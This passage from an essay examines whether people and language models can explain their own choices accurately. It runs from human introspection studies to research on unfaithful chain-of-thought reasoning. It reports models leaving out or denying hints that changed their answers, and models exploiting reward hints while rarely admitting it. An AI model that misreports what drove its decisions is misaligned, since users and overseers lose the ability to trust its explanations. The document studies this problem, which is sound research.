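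Ericsson and Simon accept the finding that people explaining their behaviour afterwards did no better than observers. They attribute the errors to experimenters asking about information that participants had never attended to. This explanation narrows the 1977 claim, but it does not help someone who wants to discover an influence that nobody noticed. A think-aloud record can accurately report a person's thoughts and still omit what changed their answer. If the students who answered "Tide" had been thinking aloud, they might have mentioned their mother's detergent or the box, but probably not the word pair "ocean-moon", unless it had come to mind as they answered.

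In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) proposed four requirements for a good test of awareness. The questions should come during the decision or as soon as possible afterwards, and should give people the same cues they had when deciding. They should concern only information relevant to the behaviour, and the answers should not depend on pressures such as the wish to look good. Newell and Shanks argue that the stocking experiment fails the relevance requirement, because position affected only the order in which shoppers compared the stockings. They liken the shoppers to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and chooses Thursday's. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her. But her explanation, like the shoppers', would still leave out any effect of the order.

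A philosophical commentary published with Newell and Shanks makes a different objection. The stockings were identical, so shoppers had no good reason to prefer any of them, and any reason they gave was bound to be wrong. The commentary compares this to testing colour vision in low light, and suggests that introspection may work well when people do have reasons. This is a fair criticism of the stocking experiment, but it is less persuasive against the job-applicant experiment, in which participants had many real reasons to like or dislike the applicant.

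### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, also considered the stocking task contrived and wanted to study a simple, common kind of choice. They showed participants photographs of two women's faces and asked which was more attractive, then showed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On some trials, they used a card trick to show the rejected photograph instead. In their first study, published in 2005, participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. The researchers called this effect choice blindness.

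Participants who did not notice the swap then explained a choice they had not made. Some cited a feature that only the substituted face had, such as blonde hair when they had picked the dark-haired woman. That feature cannot have been why they chose, so these cases are unusually clear examples of confabulation. Nisbett and Wilson had to compare groups to show that an explanation was wrong, whereas here a single answer can be enough.

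The 2006 paper tests whether confabulated reasons sound different from genuine ones. Eighty people each chose one face from each of 15 pairs, with four seconds to consider each pair. They explained six of their choices, and for three of those six the experimenters had swapped the photographs. Participants noticed 27.5% of the swaps. That left 163 usable explanations of swapped choices to compare with 228 explanations of unswapped ones. Some participants answered briefly, while others talked for up to a minute with encouragement from the experimenter.

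The researchers expected large differences. They measured more than 30 features, including hedges such as "perhaps", pauses, laughter, nouns, adjectives and pronouns. Only two differed significantly, and only in the longer explanations. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words in genuine explanations and 7.8% in the others, and positive adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7%. With so many measures, one would expect a couple of such differences by chance. Neither difference appeared in the explanations from the 2005 study or survived a statistical correction for the number of comparisons. With the same methods, the researchers found more than twenty differences between men's and women's explanations, so the methods could detect differences in this material.

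These results show that a fluent, specific reason is poor evidence that someone has consulted the decision they are explaining. They do not show that people also confabulated their explanations of their real choices. People have a fairly small stock of reasons for liking a face, such as the eyes, the smile or the hair, so someone who remembers liking a woman's eyes and someone who makes up that reason may use the same words. The researchers also did not measure what had determined the real choices, so they could not tell how many of those explanations were accurate.

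The swap limits what we can infer about ordinary explanations. A participant who has looked at two unfamiliar faces for four seconds may have only a weak memory of the choice, and the experimenter then supplies misleading evidence about it. People might construct reasons under these conditions but remember their actual reasons when shown the face they chose. The researchers also consider the opposite possibility, that participants gave their original reasons even after a swap, but reject it as strained because the explanations often fitted the substituted face so well.

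### Clinicians, stockbrokers and doctors

To check whether genuine reasons are accurate, a researcher needs to know what each person's choices depended on. The older studies of clinicians and stockbrokers had this information in the form of revealed weights for each expert. Newell and Shanks describe one such study, in which 13 stockbrokers assessed shares using eight factors. The correlation between their revealed and reported weights was only 0.34. Experts in these studies tended to overstate their reliance on minor factors and understate their reliance on major ones.

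Nisbett and Wilson had asked for controls for causal theories because they suspected that experts were only repeating their training. The 13 stockbrokers fit this view poorly, since each of the eight factors was the most important according to at least one of them. If they were repeating a common theory, they should have agreed more, although each may have had their own.

Newell and Shanks think the low correlations partly reflect poor measurement. Researchers estimated revealed weights from every judgment, but usually asked for reported weights only once, at the end. An expert asked how important a factor is might also answer with how well it predicts illness or profit, rather than how much they relied on it. Artificial cases create another problem. In real patients, excess weight and high blood pressure usually go together, and a doctor may use either one as a sign of the same risk. If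 the researcher makes the two vary independently, a doctor who switches between them will have a moderate revealed weight on each, but may report that both are very important.

People described their own judgments more accurately when researchers changed the way they asked. Lagnado and colleagues had people learn to make predictions from several cues and rate their reliance on each cue after every prediction. The ratings correlated strongly with the weights revealed by their predictions. Harries and colleagues went back to general practitioners who had made prescription decisions about 130 hypothetical patients ten months earlier. They showed each doctor 12 bar charts of revealed weights, one of which was the doctor's own, and asked for the three that seemed closest to how the doctor decided. The doctors included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

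This recognition test is similar to the control that Nisbett and Wilson wanted. The other 11 charts came from doctors in the same study. If the doctors had known only what the textbooks recommend, they would each have picked the three charts closest to the textbooks, and only about a quarter of them would have included their own. About half did, so the doctors must have known something about how they differed from one another, though their knowledge was far from complete. They need not have learned it by introspection, since a doctor could have noticed over years of practice that she worried more about blood pressure than her colleagues did.

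Researchers have disagreed about whether people can explain their own behaviour better than observers can. Peter White, whom Johansson and colleagues quote, wrote in 1987 that tests of this had so far been inconclusive and that refining them would probably be pointless. Newell and Shanks, however, cite three studies from the 1980s as clear evidence that people do explain their own behaviour better.

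### A hundred choices between homes or films

Morris and colleagues returned to the question with larger samples, better statistical models and paid observers. Their five main studies included 1,144 people from the United States. In three of the studies, participants made 100 choices between two options, each described in a table with nine attributes. Two of these studies used imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. One gave everyone the same choices, and the other generated a new set for each person. The third study used real films, with attributes such as the quality of the plot and dialogue, and participants later had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen.

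Afterwards participants reported how much each attribute had mattered to them and in which direction. They also reported whether they had used any of three shortcuts: choosing on a single attribute, treating every attribute they cared about as equally important, or noting which option was better on each attribute and ignoring by how much, so that a home of 2,000 square feet simply beats one of 1,600. The researchers fitted six methods to each person's choices, the full linear rule and five made from these shortcuts, alone or combined. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone used the linear rule, but only 40% of these participants did, so those studies had probably mismeasured the accuracy of many people's reports.

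| Result | Homes, same choices for all | Homes, new choices for each | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation of reported and revealed weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Named the full choice method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The high correlations for homes should be read with care, because about half the participants in those studies used a single attribute, compared with 15% in the film study. Anyone who bases every choice on size, and says so, gets a correlation of 1. But the averages fell only slightly when Morris and colleagues left out the participants who used a single attribute. They also checked whether participants scored well merely because they knew which attributes they had ignored. When they looked only at each person's three most heavily weighted attributes,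 the average correlations were 0.71 and 0.80 for homes and 0.42 for films.

People knew less about their choice method than about their weights. Between 35% and 47% of participants identified their method correctly, well above the roughly 17% expected from random guessing among six methods, but more than half got some part of it wrong. Someone could know that size mattered most to them without knowing whether they had considered how much larger one home was or only which was larger.

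The results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home-rental task to 147 people in the field of decision research, most of them academics, and asked them to predict the average correlation between reported and revealed weights. Their average prediction was 0.44, and only three people predicted 0.80 or higher. Senior faculty had the lowest average, 0.32. However, the average prediction of 36% for the choice method was almost exactly right.

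To test for privileged access, the researchers paired each of 421 new participants with someone from the first home study or the film study. These observers saw all 100 of that person's choices and then answered the same questions about how the person had chosen. The researchers paid the observers, but not the original participants, according to their accuracy. The observers' average correlation was still 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films, or about 0.63 and 0.32. The original participants were also 24% to 35% more likely than the observers to name the full choice method correctly.

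This is a much harder test than the one Nisbett and Wilson proposed, in which observers had only a general description of the situation. Someone who relied only on common beliefs about homes, or on their own past choices, should have done no better than these observers. However, the observers' 0.63 for homes was higher than the 0.44 that the specialists had predicted for the choosers themselves. Anyone who watches people make such choices can therefore learn much of what those people could say about them.

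The choosers' advantage might come from other kinds of private knowledge. Someone who already knows they hate small homes may report a high weight on size without having noticed what they did in the experiment. Morris and colleagues looked for signs of this. If the source were long experience of choosing homes, more experienced people should have been more accurate, but they were not. If it were beliefs common to people of a particular background, observers from a similar background should have done better, but they did not. These results make both explanations less likely, but they do not rule out a purely personal belief such as "I can't stand noise", which need not come from either source.

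Accuracy also varied greatly between individuals, from near perfect to worse than chance. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured reliably predicted it, including people's ratings of their own insight. People's fairly good average accuracy therefore gives little assurance about any particular person, even one who claims to know themselves well.

The experiment was well suited to accurate reports. The table named all nine attributes, and the questionnaire later listed the same nine, so participants did not have to work out what might have influenced them. All nine were sensible reasons for choosing a home or a film. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that questions would follow. These are good conditions for accurate reports under Ericsson and Simon's theory, because people attend to the relevant information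 as they use it. Nisbett and Wilson had acknowledged that their experiments did not test people who knew in advance to watch their own thinking.

The study also could not have detected the kind of influence that made the stocking experiment famous. The researchers randomized which option appeared on which side, and they excluded anyone in the choice studies who picked the same side more than 80% of the time. This sensibly removes careless participants, but it would also remove anyone with a very strong position bias. Morris and colleagues add that people may be less accurate about choices involving other people, where they may not want to know or admit their biases.

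### How much of the 1977 claim survives

The claim that people have little or no access to their own choice processes is hard to defend for choices like these. Nisbett and Wilson could reply that how much someone cares about traffic noise is an evaluation, and that they always accepted that people know their own evaluations. But when people choose by a linear rule, their processes differ mainly in the weights. Either knowing the weights counts as knowing process, and the 1977 claim is wrong about these choices, or it counts as knowing content, and the claim covers little of what we want to learn when we ask someone why they chose a flat.

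The Association for Psychological Science's *To Know Thyself, Turn to Science* describes a study in which Wilson's team asked students how their moods related to factors such as sleep and the weather. The students had some idea but made several errors, and other students who guessed about the average person gave similar answers. Wilson concluded that people have privileged information about themselves, but that "it doesn't seem to give us much advantage over strangers". This is compatible with the results of Morris and colleagues, because people don't choose their moods by comparing attributes in a table. To learn that poor sleep makes you irritable, you have to notice a pattern over many days, and Nisbett and Wilson had good evidence that people are bad at noticing such patterns.

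The claim that people overlook implausible influences has held up better, although psychologists disagree about how common such influences are. Newell and Shanks found little convincing evidence of unconscious influences in the areas of decision research they reviewed. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) agreed that research had not established a significant role for an "intelligent cognitive unconscious", but warned against concluding that unconscious influences do not exist. Sher and Winkielman (2014) thought that Newell and Shanks had understated the evidence for them. But even on the most sceptical view, the experiments with word pairs and bystanders still show that something can change what people do without appearing in their explanations. The accuracy that Morris and colleagues found does not contradict this, because they asked only about plainly visible influences.

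Nisbett and Wilson's account of where explanations come from also remains plausible when people did not attend to the real cause or have forgotten it. Choice blindness experiments support the account because people in them easily produce reasons unrelated to their original decision.

Morris and colleagues suggest a more direct test of whether people's reports are grounded. A researcher could alter how people choose in a way they would be unlikely to predict, for example with subtle visual cues, and see whether their reports change to match. Prior beliefs could not easily explain a correct report of the new process. Changes to how people choose are usually small and hard to control, but fine-tuning makes such changes much easier to produce in a language model.

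## What the account predicts for a language model

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to screen applicants for nursing jobs. The model reads the job advertisement and applications from Rosa and Ellen, then recommends interviewing Rosa. When a manager asks why, it cites Rosa's years in intensive care.

Nisbett and Wilson's account applies to this answer only if models, like people, explain their choices by judging what would be plausible. The argument that they do has four steps:

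1. A model trained on human writing has absorbed people's causal theories, including theories about why employers prefer one nurse to another.
2. Ordinary training rewards explanations that read well and seldom checks them against the computation they describe.
3. Nothing guarantees that the computation behind the explanation reads the one behind the choice.
4. So, by default, a model's explanations will follow plausibility.

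### Causal theories in the training text

People often write about why they and others do things. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) notes that large collections of text contain causal descriptions, and that people tell stories linking behaviour to motives and feelings. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) sets out the more general argument that the most efficient way to predict a text may be to encode its writer's beliefs and intentions. Someone continuing the series 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 does better by recognizing the prime numbers than by memorizing the list. Similarly, a network continuing the sentence "We chose her because" would predict better if it had encoded what employers consider a good reason. Models also share some of people's smaller habits of explanation. According to *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), they tend to continue "Gary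 feared Anna because" with something about Anna, but they don't tend to do this with "Gary scared Anna because".

However, the training text also includes psychology. The shoppers in the stocking experiment had probably never heard of position effects, whereas a model has probably read about them, and perhaps about Nisbett and Wilson's experiments. It might mention the order of the applications because it has learned that order often matters, without detecting any effect on its own choice. The theory it uses may also be about AI systems rather than people. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) argues that models describe themselves using a theory of AI assistants in general. A model could still rely on plausibility in these cases, but it is harder to predict what it will find plausible.

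### What training checks

A model first learns to explain choices by predicting what people wrote about theirs. Almost none of that text describes the model's own choices. Developers then usually train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) partly attributes models' coherent, human-like narratives to this method. A rater can judge whether experience in intensive care is a good reason to interview Rosa, but not whether it affected the model's choice. To find that out, someone would at least have to remove the experience from her application and run the model again. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says there is no evidence that training methods that improve task performance also encourage faithful explanations.

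Developers could make these checks, though, by measuring what a model's choices depend on and training it to give explanations that match. Researchers have begun to do this. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to report how heavily they weigh each factor in a decision, and *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trains them to predict how they would behave if the input were different. The argument describes ordinary training, so it doesn't cover a model trained this way. The model's reports might still lack grounding, because *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning can produce accurate reports through causal bypassing.

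### Whether the explanation reads the decision

When the manager asks why, the network runs again on a text that now includes its choice. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, points out that this second run need not use the activations that drove the choice. The network could instead infer a likely reason from the two applications and its answer, Rosa.

Barez and colleagues give another reason to expect a mismatch. A network does many things in parallel, while an explanation describes one step after another. In their example, a network asked for 24 ÷ 3 might recall the answer, recognize the eight times table and compute the division at the same time. A step-by-step account would describe at most one of these.

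But the choice and the explanation come from the same network, and much of the earlier computation remains available when the network produces the explanation. As the network processes text, each layer stores numbers called keys and values for every word fragment in the key/value cache, and the network uses them to process later text. Wu and Shomali (2026), in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, explain that information can move between positions in a text only through this cache. Later computation must therefore retrieve what it needs from the cache or work it out again. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) reports that models can even store a conclusion in the cache while still processing the prompt.

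Suppose a language model represents Rosa's experience as a strength when it chooses her. If that representation is still in the cache when the manager asks why, it could make the model more likely to write "experience". The report would then be grounded in that representation, and the model would need no special mechanism for introspection.

This is a serious objection, but it shows only that the explanation could use the decision process. Wu and Shomali found that models can store information in the cache that they rarely read out. An explanation might also draw on the facts that went into a decision without any information about how they affected it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this distinction for people. The hospital's model has access to the order of the applications because it is in the text. To report a position effect without relying on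 general knowledge, the model would also need information about how the order changed its choice.

If the model writes out a comparison of the nurses before choosing, both the choice and the later explanation can draw on that text. Barez and colleagues discuss the view that written reasoning is a necessary part of the computation on hard tasks. But a model may be able to choose between two nurses without writing out any reasoning, in which case the comparison could be a rationalization of a choice the network had already computed.

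### From no guarantee to a default

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* argues that an architecture optimized for plausibility will systematically produce coherent but ungrounded explanations. The first three steps don't support a claim this strong, because an explanation may still be linked to the decision even if nothing guarantees the link. Nisbett and Wilson's argument had a similar gap.

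A model can also be right about itself without a record of its decision. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, note that a model might predict its own behaviour by simulating its own forward pass (a single run of the network). If the manager asks whether Ellen would have won with Rosa's experience, the model can consider that case with the same network that would decide it. Another model would have to use a different network, which might decide differently. It is therefore better to treat the fourth step as a hypothesis and test its consequences.

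### Six predictions and what would refute them

Suppose the hospital's advertisement requires a current nursing licence, and the model applies this rule. It also favours whichever applicant comes first and gives no weight to volunteer work. Someone has also fine-tuned it to prefer applications with odd reference numbers. Nisbett and Wilson's account then makes the following predictions.

| Prediction | At the hospital | What would refute it |
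|---|---|---|
| Position and anchoring effects go unmentioned | The model never says that Rosa came first | It cites order when order changed its choice, and not otherwise |
| Plausible but idle factors get credit | It says that Rosa's volunteer work helped her | It credits volunteer work only when volunteer work has an effect |
| Accuracy is high where a convention states the rule | It correctly says that it rejects anyone without a licence | It describes the licence rule no better than an arbitrary one |
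| An outside observer does as well | Another model, given a description of the task, names the same causes equally accurately | The model is reliably more accurate than an equally informed observer |
| Reports fail for arbitrary rules | It explains a choice based on reference numbers by citing experience | It names the reference numbers without seeing any of its past choices |
| Stated confidence follows plausibility | It is surer about volunteer work than about order | It is surer of real causes than of equally plausible false ones |

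To measure the position effect for Rosa, a researcher can present the same two applications in both orders and compute

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{Rosa} \mid \text{Rosa first}) - P(\text{Rosa} \mid \text{Rosa second})$$

If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, coming first raises her chance by 30 percentage points. Testing for anchoring, in which a number seen earlier pulls a later estimate towards it, needs a similar comparison. The researcher could ask for a score out of 100 and change only the example score in the prompt.

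If the model leaves order out of its explanation, that alone is fairly weak evidence of confabulation. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that explanations compress the reasoning behind an answer and cannot reasonably include every influence. Eftekharizadeh adds that the computation behind an explanation might use a factor that the explanation doesn't name. A researcher should therefore also ask the model directly whether order mattered, because a false denial is harder to attribute to brevity. If the model reports a position effect whether or not there was one, its report is not evidence that it can explain its decisions accurately.

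Removing a factor on its own may not show whether it is idle. Suppose that Rosa's volunteer work and her experience are each enough to win her the interview. Removing either one would leave the decision unchanged, but removing both would change it. Barez and colleagues describe the same problem inside networks, where one route can produce the answer when a researcher blocks another. A researcher should therefore vary a factor in combination with others before calling it idle.

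The model would describe the licence rule correctly whether it relied on a causal theory or had real access to its decision process. For this reason, Nisbett and Wilson expected university admissions officials to describe their weights reasonably well, especially if they received regular feedback on whether they were following the rules. A more informative test would be for the hospital to fine-tune the model to ignore licences but leave the advertisement unchanged. If the account is right, the model will still say it requires a licence.

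The comparison with an observer depends on which observer the researcher chooses. A different model may have a different theory of hiring, so its errors need not match the first model's even if both rely on plausibility. Asking the same model about AI systems in general, as Blandfort and Pawar do, keeps the theory constant, but the answers might still draw on information the model has about itself, so using both observers is safer. Researchers can learn little from either comparison if the model's choices are ordinary.

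If the model correctly reports that it prefers odd reference numbers, the prediction about arbitrary rules fails. The report might still not depend on the preference itself, since whatever produced the preference could also have produced the report directly (causal bypassing).

Nisbett and Wilson made the prediction about confidence themselves and called it "eminently testable". They thought people feel certain about a cause when there are few candidates, when the cause is salient and highly plausible, and when they have seen it accompany the outcome before. On their account, confidence can track accuracy when the real causes are plausible, so a fair test has to compare true and false causes that seem equally plausible.

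### What the revised human evidence predicts

The results of Morris and colleagues suggest more favourable predictions. If the hospital presents applicants in a table, with attributes such as experience, qualifications and notice period, the model should report how much weight it gave each attribute fairly accurately, and somewhat more accurately than an observer who has read its choices. It should report its method less accurately, such as whether it used the number of extra years of experience Rosa had or only the fact that she had more.

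Both accounts predict that the model will miss the effect of order, and both allow for accurate reports of an ordinary preference for experience. They differ most clearly when the model gives a visible attribute an unusual weight. Suppose fine-tuning has led the model to prefer nurses with less experience. If it relies on a general theory of hiring, it will say it prefers more experience, but if it knows its own weighting as well as the people in the home studies knew theirs, it will correctly report that it prefers less.

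A model may explain its choices less accurately when it judges real applications than when it judges attributes listed in a table. Morris and colleagues think it plausible that people have less access to an attribute's influence when the attribute is described less explicitly. A model might also not admit to an influence, just as people may hide their biases about others. If its training discouraged remarks about ethnicity, it might not mention that an applicant's name had affected its choice, even if it could detect the effect. Better access would not fix this, because the failure would be one of honesty.

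### Missing records and choices never made

People's explanations may get worse as they forget, but a model's record does not fade. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) shows that later text leaves the stored results of earlier text unchanged. If a program deletes those results and runs the same model on the same text, it gets essentially the same numbers back. An hour's delay between the choice and the question should therefore make no difference. But if the manager asks in a fresh context window, the model has no record of choosing Rosa. It can still draw on whatever its weights encode about its preferences, or simulate the choice. If it fails to explain the choice in the fresh window, it might still have been able to do so in the original conversation.

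Models also make it easier to measure what an explanation should have included. A researcher can run the same model on each version of Rosa's application, with no memory of the others, and measure how the changes affect that model's judgment of her, instead of comparing groups of readers as Nisbett and Bellows had to. The model is still given only one version when it explains its decision, so Smith and Miller's objection applies to it too.

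Finally, a researcher can edit the transcript so that the model appears to have picked Ellen, then ask why. This resembles the choice blindness experiments, but the model has no memory outside the transcript that could expose the swap. Eftekharizadeh assigns answers to models in some of his tests. No explanation can describe how the model made this choice, because the model never made it. If the model fluently defends choosing Ellen, it can evidently construct reasons from the applications and the stated choice. It might not do this when it explains its real choices, and the same is true of people.

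The swap is most informative when the model strongly preferred Rosa. Its processing of the applications could still favour her after the edit. If its explanation drew on that processing, the model might disown the choice of Ellen or defend it less confidently. If the model defended Ellen as readily as Rosa, this would fit Nisbett and Wilson's account.

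## Influences that models' explanations leave out

If models explain their decisions by giving reasons that sound plausible, we would expect their explanations to leave out influences that would sound absurd as reasons. Researchers usually test this by running a model on a case, changing one feature and running it again. If the answer changes, they check whether the explanation mentions that feature.

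Suppose the hospital's model recommends Rosa. A researcher then adds a sentence to the prompt saying that a senior doctor favours Ellen, and the model recommends Ellen. If the model's explanation cites only Ellen's references, it leaves out the sentence that changed the recommendation.

A researcher can use a fresh context window to find out what a model would have answered without a particular feature of the prompt, and so judge a single explanation. Psychologists can't do this with people, because someone who answers the same question twice remembers the first answer. In the word-pair experiment, for example, nobody could tell which students the pairs had influenced.

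Randomness limits this advantage. Programs usually pick each word partly by chance, so a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose it chooses Ellen with probability $p_0$ without the doctor's opinion and $p_1$ with it, and the opinion never counts against her. Then the opinion is responsible for a share

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

of the recommendations of Ellen that follow it. If the probability rises from 0 to 1, the share is 1 and the doctor's opinion made the difference every time. If it rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the share is a half, as with the word pairs, and the researcher again can't tell which recommendations the opinion caused. Researchers therefore turn the randomness down or run each version many times.

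### From answer positions to hints

Turpin and colleagues made the test well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions, each preceded by several solved examples. In one version, the right answer in every example was the first option, and the models became more likely to choose the first option for the new question. In their step-by-step explanations, the models gave other reasons for the choice and, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, never mentioned the pattern. This closely resembles the stocking study, in which position also affected people's choices and they gave other reasons.

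*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* reproduced this kind of result with three small models. In one condition, black squares marked the correct option in the examples and a randomly chosen option in the new question. In others, the prompt included a professor's opinion or a line of data that seemed to give the answer. When one of these cues changed a model's answer, the written reasoning left it out at least 80% of the time, and nearly every time for the squares and the line of data.

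Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added six kinds of hint to exam questions and gave the questions to models trained to write out long reasoning before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so lack of space is an unlikely explanation. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they did so more often but mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

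In 2026, Young tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 newer or comparable models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, and Young counted a case only if the model switched to that answer when given the hint.

Young then used two methods to decide whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. In one, a language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, reasoning that contained certain phrases counted as acknowledging the hint, and a panel of three models judged the rest. The table leaves out the sixth hint, which reordered the options and changed few answers.

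| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, single judge | Acknowledged, phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

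The overall rate was 69.7% by the single judge and 82.6% by the other method. Much of the disagreement probably arises because a model can mention a hint without saying that it relied on it. Its reasoning might note the professor's opinion, include a plan to check it, and then give arguments for the same answer. This reasoning contains the word "professor" but presents the opinion as having made no difference. The second method counts it as an acknowledgment, while a judge looking for dependence may not. Dependence matters more than mention to someone who wants to know why the model chose an answer.

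The rate varied even more between models than between methods. When scored by the single judge, it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it had little to do with model size. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. It therefore makes little sense to quote a single rate for how often language models disclose what influenced them.

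Chance may also have lowered the figure for the model's supposed earlier answer. This hint changed the answer in only 11% of runs, compared with 54% for the unauthorized answer, and Young ran each question only once without a hint. The models were on their least random setting, but this doesn't guarantee identical answers. If a second run without a hint would have switched to the same wrong option 3% of the time, about 180 of the 650 changes would have been due to chance, and the models would have been right not to mention the hint in those cases.

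These results fit Nisbett and Wilson's account less well than Turpin's results do. An expert's opinion is a respectable reason to choose an answer, so a model that judged causes by plausibility should readily cite it. By the single judge's ratings, models failed to cite it almost half the time. They more often acknowledged using an answer that someone had obtained without permission. Plausibility alone doesn't explain this pattern, so something else probably affects what models mention.

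### Before the answer and after it

The reasoning a model writes before it answers resembles a person thinking aloud, while an explanation it gives afterwards resembles what Nisbett and Wilson's participants said when an interviewer asked them to explain their responses.

A model's written reasoning is only loosely comparable to a person's thinking aloud. Thinking aloud should barely affect how a person solves a problem, whereas a model takes its written reasoning as input for everything that follows, so the reasoning can be part of what produces the answer. Explanations that a model gives afterwards are also only loosely comparable to those of Nisbett and Wilson's participants, who had only their memories, because the model can draw on the exact text of its earlier reasoning if the program keeps it in the context window.

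Models often mention an influence in their reasoning but omit it from their final answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the written reasoning and final answers from the same experiment for words related to the hints. Of 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer the hint suggested, 55.4% had such words in the reasoning only, 32.4% in both places, 11.8% in neither and 0.5% in the answer only. In an extreme case, the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B contained hint-related words 93% of the time, but none of its 819 final answers did.

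These figures probably overstate the gap. The prompt asked the models only to select an answer, so some answers may have omitted the hint because they were short. The search words also included "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", which could easily appear by chance in thousands of words of reasoning. But when a model had just written about a professor's opinion in its reasoning, a failure to register the opinion can't explain why its final answer left it out.

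*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) examines the same gap by planting a reason in the model's written reasoning. One such reason is that Einstein should be left out of an answer because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. A more extreme one is hatred of humans. The planted text affected what the models wrote, but they did not disclose it. Because the experimenters planted the reason, they know what the model had to report, which they rarely know about a person. However, the model did not write that reason itself and may treat planted text differently from its own.

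Models sometimes deny an influence outright. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier findings in which reasoning models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while using a hint to answer. For anyone relying on the explanation, such a denial is worse than an omission. Readers can see that it is false because the hint is in the prompt. To check a denial that the hint changed the answer, they would have to run the model again without the hint.

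### "Could" and "did"

Small changes to the question can completely change a model's self-report. *The Self-Report Inversion* (2026), a single-author preprint, tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30 questions with numerical answers. Each prompt included an anchor, a misleading figure that was about three times the true value or a third of it. For example, one prompt included the sentence "Some sources estimate the population of Senegal at 54 million", when the true figure is about 18 million.

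When first asked to list anything in the prompt that could bias their estimate, the models named the anchor 100% of the time if they made the list before estimating and 99.4% if they made it afterwards. Yet the anchor had clearly shifted the typical estimate, by at least 15%, for only 8 of the 60 combinations of question and model. When then asked for only those elements that had actually changed the estimate, the models named the anchor 8.9% of the time before estimating and 5.0% afterwards.

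Nearly all the answers to the first question were "yes", which was correct because a misleading figure could bias an estimate. A model can give that answer with only a causal theory about anchoring. When the author replaced the anchor with the irrelevant line "Survey item 47 of 50", the models named that line only 24% to 32% of the time. They were apparently judging which parts of the prompt looked capable of biasing someone.

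Answers to the second question detected the anchor's influence much better than chance, but they missed most of the affected estimates. Of the 360 runs with this question, 24 produced an estimate at least 15% closer to the anchor than the model's typical estimate without one. The models named the anchor in 10 of those 24 runs (41.7%) and, as false alarms, in about 15 of the other 336 (4.5%).

Even the correct reports may not have come from introspection. For seven of the eight combinations in which the anchor had a clear effect, the model's typical answer was the anchor itself. The model had apparently treated the figure as a sourced fact, and anyone who saw the model give Senegal's population as 54 million could have guessed why. This can't fully explain the reports made before the estimate, when there was no estimate to read, but a model could still have predicted that it would use the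 figure.

The anchor also affected estimates less often when the model was asked to list possible biases. It shifted the typical estimate in 13.3% of combinations when the model gave only a number, in 8.3% when the model listed possible biases first, and in 6.7% when it listed them afterwards. These differences come from a handful of cases and could be chance. But a researcher who measures an influence in one kind of run and asks about it in another may be asking about an influence that was absent from the second run.

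Nisbett and Wilson had expected people to overreport an influence when asked about it directly, because the question makes it sound plausible. The anchoring study adds that asking what could have influenced a decision calls for different information than asking what did. An auditor who asks a model what could have biased its advice will get a list of generally recognized biases. To learn what affected that particular advice, the auditor would have to ask what did, then check the answer with a second run.

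### Professed views and actual choices

People may sincerely support equal treatment and still favour one group when they hire. Bai, Wang and colleagues looked for a similar gap between stated views and decisions in language models in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025). Timothy Wilson, Nisbett's co-author from 1977, edited the paper for *PNAS*.

OpenAI's GPT-4 did well on standard tests of bias. When a question gave too little information to say which of two people had done something, it declined to choose 98% of the time. It also overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people".

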